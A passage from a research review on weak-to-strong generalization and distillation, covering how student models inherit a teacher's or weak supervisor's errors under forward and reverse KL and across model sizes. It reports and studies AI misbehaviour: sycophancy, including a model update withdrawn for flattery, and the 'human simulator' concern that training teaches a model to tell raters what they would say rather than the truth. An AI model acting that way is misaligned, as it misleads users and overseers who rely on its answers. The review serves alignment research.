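Raising the update at that single decision was enough to make reverse KL pass on the error. In the Qwen3 student, tripling the update produced the error in 7.2% of lists. Lowering the update stopped forward KL from passing the error to the Llama student but only halved the effect in the Qwen3 student, where updates at other points evidently also affected the decision.

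The overall size of the training steps doesn't explain the difference between forward and reverse KL. At ten times the original learning rate, reverse KL changed the Qwen3 student's weights slightly more per step than forward KL did. After 42 steps, the student's error rate was below 1% under reverse KL and 22.9% under forward KL, although some reverse-KL runs had briefly shown the error earlier.

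Mixing the two losses can remove most of the protection. When forward KL made up only 5% of the mixture, the Qwen3 student's error rate reached 9.6%.

### A delay instead of a block

Reverse KL slows the copying of a rare error but doesn't remove the incentive to copy it, because the loss is still lowest when the student matches the teacher, errors included. When Li and colleagues extended training to 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs acquired the error and ended with rates of 17% to 20%, close to the teacher's. The other five stayed near zero. In a separate set of five runs using the version of reverse KL that includes every token, all five acquired the error.

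The formula partly explains this all-or-nothing pattern. Once the student starts to make the error, p rises, which strengthens the push toward making it more often. But the formula doesn't predict the timing. With its one constant fitted to other data, it implied that no run would acquire the error within 210 steps. The delay also varied between models. On the same task, two of eight Olmo runs acquired the error, but only one of 24 Llama runs did.

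The delay can disappear if the student already makes the error occasionally. Under reverse KL, the error rate of Qwen3 students rose by about 1 point in 42 steps when it started at 0.05% of samples, and by 11.7 points when it started at 0.11%. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%.

An error can also spread through a related decision that the student makes often. The researchers built a student that often continued lists past the eighth item and never stopped early. As it learned to stop through training with reverse KL, it also learned the teacher's planted error of stopping after the seventh item, and its error rate rose by 9 points. Training with a teacher that lacked the planted error corrected the overlong lists just as completely and produced almost no early stopping.

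It is unclear how far the delay extends beyond planted errors. In a mathematics experiment with a training budget about 57 times as large, a student trained with reverse KL adopted its teacher's phrases whether or not the student had used them before. Most of those phrases combined words the student already used, so they may have been easier to learn than a single improbable decision.

For weak-to-strong training, these results suggest that reverse KL would best protect a strong student from the supervisor's mistakes on questions where the student is already confident of the right answer. It would protect the student much less where it sometimes makes the same mistakes on its own. *ErrOPD* alone does not show that this holds when the student is the larger model. It also leaves open whether reverse KL delays rare good behavior in the same way.

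### Errors that greedy decoding hides

Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most probable next token. If a student assigns 20% probability to an error and 80% to the correct continuation, greedy decoding never produces the error, but users who receive sampled answers would see it about one time in five.

This happened with the Qwen3 students, whose greedy lists nearly all remained valid while their sampled lists contained the planted error at about the teacher's rate. Greedy decoding did reveal some damage in the Llama and Olmo students, so it is an unreliable check but not useless. Some evaluations repair incomplete lists before scoring them, which hides this failure completely.

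When Li and colleagues trained students on lists sampled from the teachers, error rates rose by 19 to 23 points. The teachers' greedy lists were valid too, so training students on those would probably not have passed on the error. Using the supervisor's most probable label removes an error that it makes 20% of the time on a given input, but an error that it makes 55% of the time will then appear every time.

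Like greedy evaluation, agreement measures that count only each model's top answer miss errors that are never the student's top answer. A developer can find these errors by sampling, but needs more samples as the error rate falls. A 95% chance of seeing an error at least once takes about 300 samples if the student makes it 1% of the time, and about 3,000 if it makes it 0.1% of the time. Reverse KL stopped protecting the Qwen3 students at roughly the 0.1% rate.

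## Whether stronger students copy more or fewer mistakes

In the original weak-to-strong experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller ones did, although in chess they also recovered a smaller share of the performance gap. This is partial evidence against the common worry that copying gets worse as students get stronger, because a larger model can fit its supervisor's mistakes more closely.

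### Agreement fell as students grew

Burns and colleagues compared each supervisor's answers to the test questions with those of students of different sizes. On the language tasks, larger students agreed with the supervisor less, and the decline was especially strong on questions the supervisor got wrong. Larger students' probabilities also matched the supervisor's less closely. Reward modeling showed similar trends. Agreement also fell in chess, but the team reports only overall agreement for that task, which combines shared mistakes with shared correct moves.

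Early stopping doesn't explain the low agreement. The chess and reward-modeling students trained without it. The main text reports the same for the language-task students, but the appendix gives a stopping rule for them, based on accuracy on held-out weak labels. That rule ends training when the student agrees with its supervisor most, so if anything it should raise agreement.

The larger students reproduced the supervisor's answers less well than the smaller ones, even though they had more capacity and training rewarded them for reproducing the weak labels. The simplest form of the worry, that students with more capacity will copy the supervisor more closely, is therefore wrong for these models.

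### Lower agreement can hide more copying

On a question with two possible answers, a student that agrees with a mistaken supervisor is wrong. A larger student has more knowledge, so it would miss fewer of those questions than a smaller one if both were trained on correct labels. Agreement with the supervisor's mistakes can fall with size for that reason alone, even while the number of copied mistakes rises.

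Suppose a supervisor misses 300 of 1,000 two-way test questions, and we train two students of different sizes on its labels. We also train a copy of each on correct labels:

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor's mistakes repeated after weak labels | 210 | 150 |
| Supervisor's mistakes repeated after correct labels | 180 | 60 |
| Difference | 30 | 90 |
| Other mistakes after weak labels | 50 | 20 |
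| Other mistakes after correct labels | 60 | 20 |
| Accuracy after weak labels | 74% | 83% |
| Strong ceiling | 76% | 92% |
| PGR | 67% | 59% |

The larger student agrees with the supervisor on 50% of the supervisor's mistakes, compared with 70% for the smaller student, but the weak labels add three times as many shared mistakes in the larger student. Burns and colleagues did not report this comparison, so their results may have followed the same pattern.

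On the language tasks, PGR rose with student size, which is more encouraging. But the ceiling usually rises too, so a larger student can recover a larger share of the gap and still end up further below its ceiling. For example, a student that recovers 30% of a 10-point gap ends up 7 points below its ceiling, while one that recovers 50% of a 20-point gap ends up 10 points below. Capable models also share more mistakes without copying, so raw agreement may understate how much less a larger student copies.

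### Chess and the size of the gap

In chess, PGR fell as the student grew while the supervisor stayed the same. With the smallest supervisors, student accuracy was roughly flat across sizes while the ceiling kept rising. Burns and colleagues think the accuracy curves may even show inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. In the earlier AlexNet experiment, the more accurate of the two students also had the lower PGR.

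Agreement and PGR can fall together, as the example shows. In chess, where a position usually has many legal moves, a student can also reject the supervisor's bad move and play a different bad one, which lowers agreement without improving accuracy.

It is unclear why chess differs from the language tasks. The chess student models trained for five passes through the data instead of at most two, and learned from hard labels. Their pretraining data also included games by fairly strong human players, with an Elo rating of at least 1800. Those players did not always make the best move, whereas solving the puzzles requires finding it.

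The size of the gap between supervisor and student seems to matter in chess. Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises an even larger one. They used two intermediate models before the final student and a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of flattening. The same method brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modeling, where PGR had not fallen as the gap grew.

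### Does prior knowledge protect the student?

Larger models usually know more about a task before fine-tuning, so a wrong label has more to overcome.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. This let them vary a student's knowledge without changing the model's size. They used 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and 317 of an OLMo model with 7 billion. The supervisors had about 1 billion weights. The task was to predict which of two replies people would find more helpful or more harmless. The researchers trained only a final layer on each student, for one pass through the data.

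The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, did worse than their supervisors. Later students overtook their supervisors, and then their accuracy leveled off and fluctuated. A linear probe's performance on the task, using a checkpoint's features, predicted the student's eventual accuracy well, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data. It was a better predictor than the checkpoint's pretraining loss.

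This is good evidence that prior knowledge helps students beat their supervisors, but weaker evidence that it prevents copying, because Yao and colleagues measured accuracy and not shared mistakes. An early checkpoint may fail with any labels because its features are too poor for the task. In the theoretical part of the paper, a student that starts from random weights fails even with correct labels.

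Their simulations also suggest that the protection can fade with longer training. Students that started close to the right answer quickly became more accurate than the supervisor, but over a long run of 2,000 training steps, their error slowly rose back toward the supervisor's.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a more exact account of how prior knowledge could help. The student begins with a set of s directions that contains the right one, but it doesn't know which direction in that set is right. The weak labels help it find out. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed to bring the student's direction within an error of ε is the largest of

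s^(3/2), s/ε and 1/ε²

By this formula, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about a million labels for a student that starts with 10,000 possible dimensions and about 10,000 labels for one that starts with 100. The student with more precise knowledge can also learn from a less accurate supervisor, because the theorem requires the supervisor's error to be below roughly 1/√s.

However, the theorem only guarantees that the student's error falls to a floor, which depends partly on the supervisor's error. It also assumes that all the supervisor's features point nearly in the right direction, so it doesn't cover a supervisor with a large systematic error. Prior knowledge makes the task quicker to learn in this model, but the proof doesn't show that training removes mistakes that the student's features can represent.

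### Foreign errors and limited data

Another explanation is that a large model's features can't easily express a small model's mistakes. The projection account partly supports this, because a student doesn't inherit errors it can't express. But it doesn't predict that larger students will inherit fewer errors, because Li and Cai showed that this depends on which errors the student's features can express.

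*What Makes a Strong Model?* shows how a student could copy more mistakes as it grows. In its linear model, a student inherits the supervisor's error one-for-one in the directions it learns during training and largely avoids it in the others, so a student that learns more directions inherits the error in more of them. If the supervisor lacks a useful feature, the student may also discard what it could have learned about that feature, because the labels don't reflect it.

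So a larger model copies fewer of the supervisor's errors for this reason only if its extra features help with the task but represent those errors poorly. That may have been true of the GPT-4 family, but neither theory includes a test of this on language models.

The remaining explanation is the amount of data. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may struggle to fit a smaller model's errors when fine-tuned "with relatively limited data". A student that sees each weak label only once or twice may learn the task before it has seen enough examples to learn where the supervisor goes wrong.

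Experiments with much more data fit this explanation. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, students of three sizes learned to predict text from teachers of many sizes. The smaller the teacher, the more closely every student matched its probabilities. Fine-tuning showed the opposite pattern, with agreement lowest when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. But the two experiments differ in more than the amount of data. The distillation experiment varied the teacher, while the fine-tuning experiment varied the student, and a small teacher's predictions may be easier to learn.

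### Predicting a human supervisor

Burns and colleagues don't expect agreement to keep falling when people provide the labels. Their students had no special reason to be good at predicting small language models, but future models will probably be very good at predicting people, because human writing makes up much of their training data.

The team's concern, taken from Christiano and colleagues (2022), is that fine-tuning could teach a model to answer as its human rater would instead of correctly. A model that learns from human text learns what people believe, including what they get wrong. Answering as the rater would fits the wrong labels as well as the right ones, while answering correctly fits only the right ones. If the model can do both, training on those labels favors imitating the rater. Christiano and colleagues call a model that learns to do this a human simulator.

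A calculation shows how much depends on the ability to predict the supervisor. Suppose 80% of the labels are correct. One hypothesis treats the labels as the truth with random errors, so it gives the correct label a probability of 80%. The other predicts what the supervisor will say and is right a fraction a of the time, with matching confidence. Each label then shifts the log-odds toward the second hypothesis by an average of

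a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a) − 0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2

If the student starts with odds of a million to one in favor of the truth, the average number of labels needed to bring the odds to even is:

| How often the student can predict the supervisor's label | Labels needed |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | No number is enough |
| 81% | About 970 |
| 90% | About 80 |
| 99% | About 30 |

A student can match 80% of the labels just by predicting the correct answer, so it gains nothing from imitating the supervisor unless imitation matches more. If the student can predict even a few of the supervisor's mistakes, the evidence for imitation grows with each label, and a strong initial preference for the truth only delays the switch. Real training doesn't choose between two complete hypotheses, so these numbers illustrate the argument but don't predict how a language model would behave.

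The extreme case of this table is an experiment in which Burns and colleagues made the supervisor perfectly predictable by putting its verdict in the prompt. The student's gain over the supervisor almost disappeared.

### The Bayesian argument and a reply

A 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that weak-to-strong generalization should break down when the gap in capability between the models is large enough, at least for some amount of data. A strong enough model can represent everything that a weaker model does, so given enough of the weak model's labels, it should find that imitating the weak model fits them best.

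The author also explains why this might take a very large gap. Suppose a weak model is uncertain whether a coin always lands heads or always lands tails. Sampling its predictions one at a time gives a mixture of heads and tails. A student limited to those two hypotheses can't reproduce the mixture, because it needs a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair.

Similarly, suppose 90% of a supervisor's answers are good and 10% are bad. A student that can represent only "always answer well" and "always answer badly" will settle on answering well, since that fits the labels better. A stronger student could represent the 90–10 mixture and copy it, including the bad answers. The author compares this to emulating an old games console, which takes a computer much more powerful than the console.

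On this view, copying could fall as students get larger, then rise beyond some size. The original results might come from the falling part, but they don't show whether a rise would follow or where it would begin. The author calls that an empirical question and adds that pretraining data matters too. If a student's pretraining data contained a lot of text written by its future supervisor, it might learn to imitate that supervisor much sooner.

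The post proposes making the student trust the labels less. In ordinary Bayesian updating, an observation rules out everything that contradicts it. The student could instead treat each weak label as "virtual evidence", which only shifts the odds, for example by doubling them. This alone would slow imitation but not stop it, because small shifts add up. The post therefore also proposes limiting the total influence of the weak labels, so that each new label counts for less than the one before.

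In the calculation above, a student that predicts its supervisor 99% of the time shifts its log-odds by about 0.44 per label. If the labels are weighted and their weights add up to at most 20, the total shift averages at most 8.9. The odds would still favor the truth by about 140 to 1, however many labels the supervisor gave.

The same labels also have to teach the student the task, so if the limit is too low, the student learns too little. The right level depends on how far the developer trusts the supervisor. Early stopping works somewhat similarly, since it restricts the number of updates. The author presents the idea of a limit as an unfinished sketch and doesn't think it makes superhuman performance more likely.

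### Larger models and human mistakes

People often cite three findings as evidence that larger models are more prone to repeat human mistakes. All three come from outside weak-to-strong training, and the trend with model size has held up better for some than for others.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asked language models questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The largest models were generally the least truthful, probably because they had learned the misconceptions in their training text more thoroughly. The trend did not hold for later models. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was much more truthful on this test than GPT-3.5 after training with human feedback, though only slightly better before it. TruthfulQA shows that a model can learn human errors in pretraining, but no supervisor gave the models labels for these questions.

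Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, found that larger models were more likely to give answers that matched the user's stated views. Sycophancy persists, but it depends on training as well as size. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The sycophancy tests include the user's opinion in the prompt, as the experiment with the supervisor's verdict does, whereas a student trained on weak labels normally has to infer the supervisor's opinion from the question.

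The third finding is about in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. Small models mostly ignored the reversal and relied on what the words meant. Large models were more likely to follow the reversed labels, even though they contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining.

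Later results conflict on whether this takes a large model. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models matched the reversed labels on 51.6% of film reviews in one dataset and 52.6% in another. With two possible labels, that is close to guessing, so the reversed examples disrupted the models' answers without teaching them the new rule. The paper also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate could not have been anything else, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, and the two always differ.

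In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), by contrast, even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights learned reversed labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech. The paper tested whether examples improved a model's score under the reversed labels, which is easier than getting the model to reverse its answers fully. Whether a model follows reversed labels probably depends on the task, the architecture and the number of examples as well as its size.

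Reversed labels also differ from weak labels because every example in the prompt supports the reversed rule, so a model that follows it has correctly inferred the task. A weak supervisor's labels are mostly right, and the correct labels are evidence against its mistakes. The result shows that capable models can override their prior knowledge when the evidence is consistent, but not that they would do so for a minority of wrong labels.

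### Newer measurements across student sizes

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) varied the sizes of both teacher and student in pretraining, with 50 billion tokens of training text for each. Students with smaller teachers still improved on downstream tasks and on text unlike their training data. On text like their training data, improvement was harder to achieve for larger students, and the student with 8 billion weights did worse with every smaller teacher tested.

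*Distillation Scaling Laws* reports a similar pattern. A student with 198 million weights always learned more from a teacher than from ordinary training, but a student with 1.82 billion weights did so only with teachers from the largest compute budget tested.

Both results show that a weak teacher is more likely to hold back a larger student than a smaller one, but neither measures how many mistakes the student copies. A larger student could learn more from the text alone, so an imperfect teacher can hold it back more even if it copies no more mistakes than a smaller student would.

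The planted-error experiment in *ErrOPD*, described in the previous section, measures copying more directly, because the students almost never made the teacher's error before training. Three Qwen3.5 students of different sizes learned from the same teacher, and with forward KL the larger ones copied its error less often.

This fits the falling agreement in the original experiments. But the evidence comes from three sizes of one model family, all smaller than the teacher, and the planted error was unrelated to a lack of ability.

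### Four variables behind "stronger"

Much of the disagreement arises because a "stronger" student can differ from a weaker one in several ways, which affect copying differently:

| What increases | Expected effect on copying, other things equal |
| --- | --- |
| Size | More, if the student can then express or fit more of the supervisor's errors |
| Prior knowledge of the task | Less |
| Ability to predict the supervisor | More |
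| Amount of weak data | More for systematic errors, less for random ones |

The effect of size alone is the least certain. Larger models generally memorize wrong labels faster, but memorized labels don't necessarily affect answers to new questions. Added capacity can also help the student represent the correct rule, which gives it an alternative to the supervisor's rule.

Prior knowledge gives the student an alternative answer when a label is wrong. The checkpoint experiments support this indirectly and suggest that prior knowledge matters most when training is short.

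A student's ability to predict its supervisor has, in principle, the clearest effect on how many mistakes it copies, because it can copy only the mistakes it can anticipate. The main experiments tested this variable least. A student may know a lot about science and still be unable to guess which science questions a particular small model will get wrong.

Training on more data labeled by the weaker supervisor helps random errors cancel out, but it also gives the student more chances to find a pattern in the supervisor's errors. Adding data can therefore raise accuracy at first and lower it later.

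When developers scale up a family of models, the first three variables usually rise together, while experimenters tend to keep the amount of weak data fixed. In the original language tasks, larger students probably gained far more knowledge of the questions than ability to predict the supervisor, so their lower agreement with it is unsurprising. The balance is different with a human supervisor, because pretraining on human text improves both the student's knowledge of the questions and its ability to predict the supervisor.

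The balance may also depend on the task. Simple science questions appear in pretraining data along with their answers, so a large model can learn both the correct answer and what people tend to say. For tasks that no person can do reliably, such as checking a million lines of complicated code, the data contains people's judgments but few correct answers. Burns and colleagues expect a model's knowledge of such tasks to be harder to draw out. The student would then have less knowledge to counter a wrong label that it can easily predict.
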